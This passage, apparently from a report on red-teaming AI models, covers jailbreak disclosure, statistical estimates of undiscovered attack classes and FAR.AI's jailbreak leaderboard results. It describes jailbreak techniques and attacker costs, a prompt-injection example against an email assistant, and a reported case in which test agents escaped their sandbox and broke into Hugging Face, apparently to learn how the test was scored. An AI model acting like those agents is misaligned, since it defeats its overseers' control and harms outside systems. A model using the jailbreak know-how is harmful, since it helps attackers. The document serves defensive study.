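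The same thing happened with service disruption through images and audio. Iyer and colleagues know of an attack in which an altered video made a model produce more than 200 times as much text, but their software put it and similar attacks in neighbouring cells. Two other cells have a count of zero for a better reason. For example, an attacker who wants harmful output through indirect injection has to make the model obey a planted instruction and also overcome its training to refuse, so researchers tend to treat this as a combination of techniques.

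Eighteen cells have no letter, which means that none of the six benchmarks tests them. Researchers have already published attacks that fall into 14 of these cells, and some of the attacks work very well. OverThink, for example, makes a model do up to 46 times as much reasoning while still giving the correct answer. All six benchmarks score attacks by the content of the answer, so they would count OverThink as a failed attack. To detect it, testers would have to measure how much text the model generates, how long it takes and how much it costs.

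Companies run private tests, as the researchers acknowledge, so a missing letter doesn't mean that developers have ignored an attack. A public test may also exist. Iyer and colleagues cite *BenchOverflow*, a 2026 paper that measures how ordinary prompts can make models produce too much text, but it is not among the six benchmarks they audited. The cells also differ in how much they matter to a given product. For instance, a stranger using a commercial chatbot can't carry out many of the attacks on a model's internals.

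The taxonomy also has gaps. Iyer and colleagues checked it against another survey and found that their collection contained only eight of the survey's 26 relevant attack papers. The taxonomy still included the techniques from the other 18, because papers in the collection had cited them. But the software that extracted the attacks tended to miss obscure ones, which developers are least likely to know about already.

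### How reports fail to arrive

A developer can't analyse an attack if the person who found it has no way to report it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that this happens often. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to several companies, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. They know the reporting system well, though mostly from the researcher's side.

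They say that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either have no programme for reporting security flaws or exclude jailbreaks from it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

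The programmes that do exist are narrow. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its general safety bounty, and its separate biology bounty accepts only people it has invited or whose applications it has approved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered them $25,000 for one prompt that made the model answer all five test questions. OpenAI (2026) has since made this an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants now have more time than some earlier bounties allowed. Anthropic's bounty of May 2025 was open for about a week, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

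People who join these programmes usually have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's agreement for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons forbids participants from discussing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even those it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think such terms protect the companies' reputations more than the public, and they quote one potential participant who found signing "a lot to ask". People who refuse to sign have no safe way to report a weapons-related jailbreak.

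The agreements can also keep a finding from other companies. If a jailbreak works on models from two developers, the person who reported it to the first may not be allowed to tell the second. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has arranged for its members to share this kind of information, but the public doesn't know how much they share.

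Developers give some reports little weight. They rate the severity of jailbreaks of their own models, often by criteria they don't publish, and they have a reason to rate it low because they like to advertise that their models withstood testing. In Gleave's experience, companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that some companies may prefer not to acknowledge reports, since a record of a known risk could help someone sue them. They have no direct evidence that this explains SpaceXAI's silence, which could also be due to having too few staff to answer reports.

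Amazon's report on Fable 5 shows that such questions are hard to settle from outside. Anthropic said during the dispute that it had received no report of even a narrow jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Its tests on other companies' models support that judgement, and US government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that they were very strong. But Anthropic was assessing an attack on its own product while trying to get that product back on sale.

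After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating how severe such jailbreaks are and opened a public channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can use the channel without signing an agreement. People who report a jailbreak aren't paid, but they can tell other affected companies and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why the company is much more open about cyberattacks than about weapons. But Anthropic also has a good reason to be more careful with weapons, since a later fix can't take back instructions that have already leaked. That would justify keeping the instructions secret, but not banning people from mentioning a jailbreak after the company has fixed it.

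### Why Google does not pay for jailbreaks

In its 2024 post, Google gave three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of its bounty programme. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its effect on other users is hard to judge. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, and it had trouble deciding when two jailbreaks were the same. It also thought that a model might have infinitely many jailbreaks, which could make fixing them all impossible.

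Google continued to exclude content-related issues when it launched a new AI bounty in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the company said a bounty was not "the right format" for addressing these issues and asked people to report them through its products instead. Google does pay for attacks that leak a victim's data or change their account.

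Deciding whether two reports are duplicates means deciding how broad a class of attack should be. If Google paid for every variation, people could earn money by rewording one attack. If it paid only once for a broad class, it might reject a report of an attack that needed a different defence. Google said in 2024 that it would give grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to work out how to recognise duplicates.

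But these are mostly reasons not to pay for each jailbreak. Google could still accept detailed reports without a reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools in its products and found a form for legal complaints and a thumbs-down button with a few labels. Neither let them describe how a jailbreak worked, so at best Google would learn about a bad answer, not the technique behind it. They also dispute Google's claim that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several fields, because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

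### A clearing house and temporary secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose changes in two stages, the first of which developers could make now. Developers would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period, and tell governments and other affected companies. They would publish their grading criteria, and ideally let researchers appeal to an independent expert. They would also accept reports all year, on cyberattacks as well as weapons, and regularly share data with one another on jailbreaks and defences.

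Later, an independent clearing house would receive reports from outside researchers and users and grade them all by the same criteria. It would notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once, give the companies a reasonable time to respond, and then help the researcher publish. The participating companies would fund the rewards. The clearing house would also publish figures on how often people found jailbreaks in each model, how severe they were, and how long the developer took to fix them.

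This is roughly how the CERT Coordination Center in the United States has handled software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems to the same center. Companies don't have to respond to these reports, so the tool's value will depend on whether they do.

The proposal allows some secrecy because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer can respond would give it to everyone, including people who want to build weapons. For this reason, security researchers traditionally accepted a delay of a few months, during which they could still warn other affected companies privately. The deadline also puts pressure on the developer, which can't bury the finding by doing nothing. Google took a similar position on the AI flaws it did pay for in 2024. It said "we buy bugs, not silence", but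 asked researchers for time to fix the flaws.

A disclosure deadline is harder to set for a jailbreak than for an ordinary software flaw. Engineers can often correct faulty code and confirm that the attack no longer works, but a new classifier may block the reported prompt and miss the next variation. Anthropic says that software flaws are generally more straightforward to patch. If the deadline passes before anyone has a good fix, the researcher has to decide how much to reveal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret and let researchers describe the finding only at a high level. That description would give other developers something to test for, but a skilled attacker might also use it to work out the rest.

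## How to estimate what has not been found

Once a developer has decided what counts as a class of attack, it can plot a discovery curve, which shows the number of distinct classes found against the effort spent looking. The curve usually rises steeply at first, because testers soon find the common classes, and flattens as more of their successful attacks repeat classes they already know. Suppose a red team records 400 successful attacks. The first 100 fall into 24 classes, the next 100 add 8 new classes, the third 100 add 5, and the last 100 add 3, for a total of 40.

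The end of that curve is nearly flat. There may be few classes of attack left, or the testers may have run out of ideas while many classes remain. The curve looks the same either way, but the developer can learn more by changing the method. If a new team with different habits finds new classes straight away, the curve flattened because the old team had run out of ideas.

The unit of effort also matters. Wei and colleagues measure their automated system partly by the number of unique, validated vulnerabilities it finds per unit of time. A faster computer would raise that number even if the system's methods stayed the same, so it helps to count attempts as well. They also track how many failures they can reproduce, because a failure that nobody can reproduce may not belong on the curve.

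### The chance that the next success is new

In the invented campaign, 12 of the 40 classes turned up only once. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next success will belong to a new class by dividing the number of classes seen once by the number of successes, which gives 12/400, or 3%. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the idea while trying to break German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War.

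This works because each of the 400 successes can be treated as if it had just arrived. It would be new only if none of the other 399 belonged to the same class, which is true of 12 of the 400. So a success picked at random from the list would have been new 3% of the time.

The algebra leads to the same place. Let pᵢ be the chance that a success belongs to class i. After n successes, class i is still missing with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the average combined probability of the missing classes is:

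E[missing] = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Class i turns up exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. If f₁ is the number of classes seen once, adding this up over all the classes and dividing by n gives:

E[f₁]/n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ by a single factor of (1 − pᵢ), so the estimate is slightly too high on average. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2018) shows that the average excess is never more than 1/n, or 0.25 percentage points here.

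The 3% applies only to successful attempts. If 2% of attempts succeed, the chance that the next attempt succeeds and reveals a new class is 0.02 × 0.03, or about one in 1,700.

Chance can also make the estimate too high or too low in any one campaign. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from N observations is within 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N) of the truth. With 400 successes and 95% confidence, that margin is about 26 percentage points, so the true figure could be from zero to 29%. The guarantee has to hold for every mix of common and rare classes, and the error is usually much smaller. A standard large-sample approximation gives a range of roughly 1% to 5%.

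A related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimator, predicts how many new classes further testing will reveal. If the team goes on to collect t times as many successes as it already has, the expected number of new classes is:

tf₁ − t²f₂ + t³f₃ − …

Here f₂ and f₃ are the numbers of classes seen twice and three times. Suppose these are six and four. For another 100 successes, t is 1/4 and the formula gives 3 − 0.375 + 0.0625, or about 2.7 new classes. A manager can compare that with the cost of getting those 100 successes. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) notes that the prediction can become unstable when t is greater than 1, so the team shouldn't use it for more additional successes than it has already collected.

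Good-Turing can also help a developer choose which tester to use next. Bubeck and colleagues studied this problem for power grids. Engineers have only minutes to find the failures that could cause a blackout, and they have several imperfect ways of guessing which ones to simulate. The algorithm makes a separate estimate for each source of guesses, adds a bonus for sources it has used little, and picks the source with the highest total. Suppose tester A has 200 successes, including two classes that A found once and nobody else found, while tester B has 50 successes and five such classes. The estimated chance that the next success reveals a new class is 1% for A and 10% for B, so the next hour should go to B.

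### How many classes there are

A 3% chance of something new could mean one missing class that accounts for 3% of successes, or 300 classes that account for 0.01% each. The Chao1 estimator gives a minimum for the number of classes, based on the 12 seen once and the six seen twice.

Suppose that all the rare classes are equally rare, and that each turns up λ times on average in 400 successes. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, then gives the share of these classes that the team will see a given number of times:

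- never: e^(−λ)
- once: λe^(−λ)
- twice: λ²e^(−λ)/2

The number seen twice divided by the number seen once is therefore λ/2. Here that is 6/12, so λ is 1. The number seen once is λ times the number never seen, so about 12 classes remain unseen. Written as one formula:

S ≥ 40 + f₁²/(2f₂) = 40 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 52

This is a minimum because real classes aren't all equally rare. If some are fairly rare and others extremely rare, the same numbers of classes seen once and twice will on average mean more unseen classes. The answer also fits the earlier estimate, since 12 missing classes with a combined probability of 3% would each account for about one success in 400.

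The formula depends heavily on a few rare finds. If three of the six classes seen twice had turned up a third time, the estimate would have been 64 instead of 52. How the team sorts its finds has a similar effect, because splitting a class seen twice can produce two classes seen once.

Vipulanandan and colleagues give an example in which Good-Turing is accurate and Chao1 is far too low. A language model answered the same question 15 times, and its answers had six different meanings, of which three appeared once and two appeared twice. To check the estimates, the researchers assumed that another 21 meanings existed, each with a 1% chance of appearing. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new meaning was 3/15, or 20%, very close to the assumed 21%. The Chao1 estimate of the number of missing meanings was 2.25, far below the assumed 21. So a developer may estimate well how often new attacks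 will appear and still badly underestimate how many different attacks remain unfound.

### Comparing what two teams find

Two teams that work separately can estimate the total from their overlap. Suppose team A finds 20 classes, team B finds 15, and 10 classes are on both lists. Team A has found 10 of B's 15, or two-thirds. If B's list is a fair sample of everything there is to find, then A's 20 classes are about two-thirds of the total:

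N = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 classes between them, so about five are left to find. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and checking how many of them turn up in the next catch. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) explains that software engineers borrowed the method to estimate how many faults a group of independent inspectors had missed.

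The method gives too low an estimate when the teams have similar habits. Suppose there are really 60 classes, 30 that use text and 30 that use audio, and neither team tests audio. Within the text classes, lists of 20 and 15 will share 20 × 15 / 30 = 10 classes on average, and the formula gives 30 again. This estimate is right for the text classes but omits all the audio ones.

Two teams that test everything can produce the same underestimate, even if they work separately, because both will find the easy attacks. Suppose 20 of the 60 classes are easy, and each team finds 80% of those but only 10% of the other 40. Each team finds 20 classes on average and they share about 13, so the estimate is again close to 30.

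If a manager divides the work so that the teams avoid each other's areas, the estimate will be too large. If the lists of 20 and 15 had only two classes in common, the formula would give a total of 150. Most red teams read the same papers and try the same published jailbreaks first, so I expect the estimate to be too small more often than too large.

### When a red team finds nothing

A red team with no successes has no classes to count. But if it drew its attacks at random from a fixed set, it can still put a limit on how many attacks in the set work. If a share p of them works, the chance that 1,000 random draws all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

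p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

At 95% confidence, then, at most about 0.3% of the set works. Statisticians estimate this limit with the shortcut 3/n, called the rule of three.

Even with a limit of 0.3%, many attacks in a large set could still work. In a set of 100 million, up to 300,000 could, and an attacker drawing at random would then need about 333 tries on average to find one. Lowering the limit to 0.03% would take 10,000 draws without a success. The limit also applies only to the set that was sampled, so one based on 1,000 failed text prompts doesn't cover audio attacks.

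A red team that found nothing can't claim even the 0.3% figure unless its tests were drawn at random. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a lack of identified risks does not mean the risks are low. It lists several things that can change what a red team finds, including the team's members, their instructions, the number of rounds they run and the tools the model can use.

### Where the assumptions fail

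All of these formulas treat attacks as independent draws from a fixed distribution, but human red-teamers try variations of whatever succeeds. Suppose 200 of the 400 successes came from one tester rewording a single jailbreak. Without those rewordings, the 12 classes seen once come from about 200 successes, so the Good-Turing estimate doubles to 6%.

Software testing offers some evidence on how much this matters. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to find any that cause a fault. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) addressed the problem that someone could run a fuzzer for a week, find no vulnerability, and have no way to say how much risk remained. He treated each test input as an animal caught in a rainforest and each kind of program behaviour as a species, which let him use the ecologists' formulas. He tested the estimates on AFL, a fuzzer that adapts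 to what it has already found. Over a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing on six open-source programs, the estimates still had fairly low bias and improved as testing went on.

That is encouraging, but a fuzzer can run millions of inputs, while a red team may have only a few hundred successes. I am reluctant to assume that the same errors cancel out in such a small sample.

Defences also change during testing. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare a bug to a closed door, because nobody can find the bugs behind it until it is fixed. They therefore treat their estimate as applying only to the software in its current state. AI safeguards can hide weaknesses in a similar way. While an input classifier blocks an attack, nobody learns whether the output classifier would have caught the answer. A red team that adds up finds from before and after a major fix is combining results from two different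 systems.

The hardest assumption to defend is that real attackers choose attacks the same way the red team does. Böhme divides the number of bugs seen once by the number of observations to estimate the chance that a fuzzer's next input reveals something new. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas apply the same formula to bugs that ordinary users run into during a trial release. This estimates the chance that the next user meets a bug nobody has reported, which is what a company wants to know when deciding whether to release the software. Applied to a red team's results, the formula estimates only the chance that the team's own next success will be new, and the next success of a criminal with different skills may be much more likely to be new.

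They call their estimate an upper bound because it is too high on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, it averaged 29.3% when the true figure averaged 27.7%. But it equaled or exceeded the true figure in only 53% of the samples, so it is not a safe limit for a company with only one set of reports. The estimate also gives trivial and disastrous bugs the same weight.

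Their method needs a record of every time a user met each bug. Public bug lists don't have this, because people usually report a bug only once, however many users it affects. Bounty programmes that pay only the first finder have the same problem. If 40 people each report a different class of bug and nobody submits a duplicate, Good-Turing estimates a 100% chance (40/40) that the next report will be of a new class.

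*SCARCE* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate how often jailbreaks would happen across a whole population of users, only some of whom are malicious. The researchers took about 200 distinct behaviours from JailbreakBench and added variants to reach about 2,000, but still considered the set too narrow to represent real users. They let the reader adjust the share of malicious users, which seems more honest than guessing it.

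### FAR.AI's random search

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), a study FAR.AI published in July 2026, puts several of these ideas into practice. It breaks jailbreaks down into 67 techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three of the techniques carry the harmful request and can work alone. Another 21 strengthen an attack, for example by giving the model a persona. Seventeen change the form of the text or turn it into another medium, and six are scripted follow-up messages. The techniques combine into more than 100 million different attacks.

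The researchers drew 1,000 of these attacks at random, spread evenly across the 23 core techniques. One experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from the same parts. The researchers ran all 1,500 against Claude Fable 5, GPT‑5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, using harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one area.

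To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per area and dropped it from any area where it failed on more than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests under the same rule, and then on the full 72. An attack that works exactly 75% of the time would pass the first stage about 97% of the time, so they probably missed few finds this way.

| Model | Finds in 1,000 random attacks | Rate | Finds in 500 expert-guided attacks | Rate | Average cost of a random find |
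| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 6.3% | 385 | 77.0% | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.8% | 231 | 46.2% | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert had half as many attacks as the random search, so the raw counts understate the difference. On Grok 4.5, the expert found about six times as many universal jailbreaks but succeeded 12 times as often per attack. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert's success rate per attack was 26 times as high. A developer who ran only the random search would have correctly identified which models were weak but greatly underestimated how easily a skilled person could break them.

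For Claude Fable 5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol, the 1,000 failed random attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to 0.3%. The 500 failed expert-guided attempts are also reassuring, but they can't lower that limit because the expert didn't choose them at random.

### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 are simply what FAR.AI spent divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. A real attacker may need only one jailbreak but has to be sure that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore calculated a second set of costs for an attacker who tries random attacks one at a time, tests each on eight requests, and tests the promising ones on about 100. In simplified form:

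cost = price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried × correction for near-duplicates

This gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. Neither range includes biology, because the random search found no universal jailbreak there on either model.

The two methods rank the models in the same order but differ on where Grok is weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok's cheapest area, at $24, but under the second method cyber is the most expensive of the four areas where an attack was found. The announcement also claims that an attack found for $58 "pulled harmful information across every domain we tested". This is hard to reconcile with the technical report, in which neither search found a universal biology jailbreak on Grok 4.5.

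As with counting classes, ten finds may be one idea in ten versions, so Timm and colleagues correct for near-duplicates by measuring how many techniques each pair of successful attacks shares. Ten equally reliable attacks with nothing in common count as ten, but if every pair shares half its techniques, they count as only 1.8, and the estimated cost rises by a factor of 5.5. I'm not sure this correction belongs in the cost, because someone drawing at random from the same pool would find a working attack just as soon however similar the working attacks were. The correction makes more sense for a developer who wants to know how many separate weaknesses to fix.

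When the search finds no successful attacks, the formula would divide by zero. Timm and colleagues replace the zero with about three, the expected number of successes at which a search would still find none 5% of the time. This gives $14,200, and they say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least that much. But the formula calculates an average cost, and an attacker could succeed for less. At the success rate used to calculate that figure, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of succeeding after spending a tenth of the money.

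The same $14,200 figure appears for every model and area where FAR.AI did not break the defences, including biology on Grok 4.5. It mostly reflects how long FAR.AI searched, so readers can't use it to tell which of these defences is strongest.

Some of the zeros could also be grading errors. The automated graders missed 23.6% of the answers that people judged to be successful jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. If the graders missed a third of its answers, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The error rate probably varies by attack, since the same graders counted ten expert-guided biology jailbreaks as successful on an older model, Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 also blocked at least 80% of plain biology requests before the model could answer, so better protection probably explains much of the result. For Claude and GPT,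 people checked 200 answers from earlier versions and found no jailbreaks that the graders had missed.

### Whether the expert found anything different

Timm and colleagues compared random and expert-guided attacks on the two weaker models in each of the five areas, which gives ten combinations of model and area. They ranked the ten by how often random attacks succeeded, and again by how often expert-guided attacks did. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Swapping first with second, third with fourth, and so on through a list of ten gives 0.94. They conclude that the expert improved attacks on the same weak points rather than uncovering a different kind of weakness.

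This is a good reason to use low-effort random search to find which areas need work, but it is much weaker evidence about kinds of attack. The expert had to use the same 67 techniques and spread the attacks evenly over the same 23 core ones, so could not invent new ones. The ranking also compares only areas, so the two searches could have exploited different weaknesses in an area and still produced the same order. Ten combinations from two models is a small sample.

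Similarly, every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack, according to the announcement. This isn't surprising, because FAR.AI built its attacks almost entirely from published ideas.

The study also leaves out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly changes a prompt based on the model's responses. Timm and colleagues excluded them because running a search for every attack and every request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for the two models with no finds. FAR.AI also deliberately held back some attacks, and it describes the leaderboard as a floor, not proof that any model is secure.

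### Whether finding flaws uses them up

If the supply of attacks is limited, each one a developer finds and fixes leaves fewer for attackers. Security researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether this happens in ordinary software. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a given program at a constant rate for long periods. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* found signs of depletion in the OpenBSD operating system. He later added a note that a larger data set showed the decline starting later and running more slowly than he had predicted.

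Even if many flaws remain undiscovered, fixing one is worth more when attackers would have found it too. In a 2004 email exchange about Rescorla's paper, another programmer objected that, in his experience, other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that independent rediscovery needed more study. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of secretly held vulnerabilities each year. The rate could be that low because many vulnerabilities exist or because people search for them in different places.

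Lbath and colleagues also examined what happened as AI systems became good at finding bugs. Organisations published 89,749 vulnerability records from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. From July to October, monthly reports of severe bugs that were at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent as in 2025. AI agents also found vulnerabilities in code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. Among the bugs they could date, Lbath and colleagues see no sign so far that the supply is running out.

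This looks like what happens when a discovery curve has flattened because existing methods have stopped finding much, and someone then introduces a new one. But AI may not explain the whole increase. Fewer than 3% of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, although most list no tool. The number of people and groups credited with finds also grew 2.6 times, so some of the increase must come from more people looking. Outside the Linux kernel, Lbath and colleagues knew the age of the bug for only 2% to 3% of records.

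Rediscovery may also be getting more common. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public. If many people search with similar AI tools, they will find more of the same bugs, as two like-minded red teams do. This could happen even if most bugs are still undiscovered.

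A language model is also a less stable target than old software. Code keeps its bugs until someone changes it, but AI developers replace their models every few months, and a new model can have new weaknesses. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with its successor, Grok 4.5. The ten biology jailbreaks that the expert had found were gone, but in each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

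## How developers handle an incomplete picture of the attacker

Any estimate of undiscovered attacks depends on who is looking for them. A developer can test its system thoroughly against the attacker in its threat model and still be wrong about what real attackers know, want or can afford. It can't delay a release until it knows everything about them, so it needs testing methods that still work when some of its guesses are wrong.

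### What a developer can get wrong

A developer can underestimate or overestimate an attacker's skill. In FAR.AI's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, an expert's attacks succeeded 26 times as often as random combinations of the same techniques, so a developer who expected only unskilled attackers would have greatly underestimated the risk. A novice's own skill also hardly matters if they can buy or copy an expert's jailbreak. The opposite mistake is to prepare for brilliant attackers and neglect simple faults. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a position paper mostly by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out that attackers target a system's weakest link, whether or not that is the AI model.

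Guesses about an attacker's budget go wrong just as easily. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using random search would need $307 to $581 to find a reliable universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer who assumed that nobody would spend more than $100 would have ruled out this attack, although many small-time fraudsters could afford it. Costs also change. If the price of running AI models falls to a tenth, a $5,000 attack will cost $500, and more people will be able to afford it.

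An attacker's patience matters most when an attack rarely works. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, someone who gives up after 20 attempts has about a 2% chance of success, but someone who makes 2,000 has an 86% chance, and software can make those attempts unattended. In August 2026, OpenAI advised organisations to stop assuming that attackers have the limited attention of individual people, because AI agents can keep working across tasks and build on one another's discoveries.

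A developer may also misunderstand what an attacker wants. If it expects theft, it will check whether private data or money has been stolen. But a company bidding for a contract might plant an instruction that makes the buyer's email assistant ignore a rival's bid until the deadline has passed. Nothing has been stolen, so a test for theft would count this as a failed attack.

A developer that misjudges what access attackers can get may leave a whole version of the system untested. Suppose it gives approved biologists a model with fewer restrictions but red-teams only the public one. A criminal who steals a biologist's password can then attack safeguards that nobody has tested. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, everyone has full access. Sinha and colleagues note that the developer can't fix weaknesses after such a release.

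Attackers can also combine several AI models. A fraudster might ask a well-guarded model to build an ordinary-looking customer login page, then use an unguarded one to write the messages that lure victims to it. A red team that tested the well-guarded model alone could correctly report that it refuses to help with fraud, but would miss this attack because the request for a login page is harmless by itself.

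Finally, a developer may leave out a kind of attacker altogether. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that AI agents it was testing in July, with some safeguards switched off, had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR, concludes that about 700 agents took part, apparently more to learn how the test was scored than to steal its answers.

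### Profiles of known attackers

Developers can replace some of their guesses with evidence about people who have already misused AI. Sinha and colleagues recommend building profiles of attackers from a system's logs and from threat intelligence, the information that organisations share about known attackers. A profile describes the goals, resources and usual methods of a certain type of attacker. The red team then imitates that attacker.

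This helps most with attackers' goals and money, but the developer learns only about attackers it notices. Suppose 90 clumsy attackers and ten careful ones use a model, and the developer catches 80% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the careful ones. It will have records of 72 clumsy attackers and one careful one. Careful attackers will make up about 1% of those records, though their real share is 10%.

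A clean record can be misleading too. If a certain kind of attack happens once every five years on average, and the attacks are independent, any given year has an 82% chance of passing without one, so a quiet year gives the developer little reason to remove that attacker from its list.

Profiles also go out of date, so Sinha and colleagues want red teams to update them frequently. For these updates, the developer has to pay analysts and monitor what its users do, so those users lose some privacy.

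### Testers with more access than an attacker

A developer that doesn't know how much access an attacker will have can give its testers more access than it expects the attacker to get. The testers might get a model without refusal training, or be allowed to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the task they want it to perform. If they still can't get a dangerous result, an attacker with less access and no more skill, time or money should also fail.

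A tester with complete access but only two days may miss something that an outsider finds in two months. Inside information can also narrow a tester's search, as one of the Chinese red-teamers interviewed by Ren and colleagues suspected.

A successful attack is harder to interpret, because the tester may have needed the extra access. The team should repeat it from an ordinary account before deciding how urgent it is. Otherwise, the developer may build a defence against an attack that no outsider could carry out.

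Reducing the safeguards can also make the test dangerous. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that, to measure what the models could do, the company ran its July tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have. A developer that tests this way needs stronger barriers around the test to make up for the weaker safeguards.

### Limits stated by effort

A developer can avoid some guesses about who the attacker is by measuring how much effort an attack takes. For example, it can record that skilled testers failed to carry out an attack in 200 hours. That record stays accurate as better tools appear, while a claim that a novice couldn't carry out the attack may not. The developer can compare the result with the resources of a lone criminal or an intelligence agency, and revise the comparison later without repeating the test.

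Still, 200 hours without a success doesn't mean that an attacker will need more than 200 hours. Suppose the testers have the same chance of success in every hour, and let T be the average time to a success. The probability of finding nothing in 200 hours is e^(−200/T). Setting this equal to 5% gives:

T = 200 / ln(20) ≈ 67 hours

So at 95% confidence, the developer can claim only that the average is at least 67 hours. If it is exactly 67, an attacker as good as the testers has a 14% chance of succeeding within ten hours. Fifty such attackers, working separately for ten hours each, would spend 500 hours in total, and at least one would almost certainly succeed. A developer therefore has to consider the total effort of everyone who might attack, even if each person gives up quickly.

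The developer also has to say whose hours it counted and which tools those people used. An expert may do in one hour what takes a novice 20, and a new automated attacker could make an old limit meaningless. Once somebody publishes a working attack, others can use it without having to find one themselves.

### Searching without a set target

These methods help little against an attacker or a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. To look for these, a developer can ask testers to explore without giving them a particular harm to produce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) calls this open-ended red-teaming and defines it as a search for previously unknown risks, or unknown routes to a risk. OpenAI's testers were exploring in roughly this way when they noticed that GPT‑4o sometimes imitated a user's voice.

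Without a definition of success, the developer can't calculate a success rate or easily compare one campaign with the next. According to Sinha and colleagues, some AI failures appear only in rare situations, and it is often unclear how to look for them. They suggest randomised tests and varying the conditions in which the system operates, but a team could do this for a month and find only harmless oddities.

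Developers also find it hard to know when to stop red-teaming. Stelling and colleagues want them to state how much time, access and expertise a team doing open-ended red-teaming gets, and to explain why that is enough. This would let outsiders distinguish three months of work by specialists from an afternoon of casual prompting, though it wouldn't settle when the search should end.

### Teams that haven't seen the list

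People who read a list of expected attacks tend to start from it. To avoid this, a developer can hire a separate team, withhold the list, and later compare the team's findings with it to identify attacks the developer had missed.

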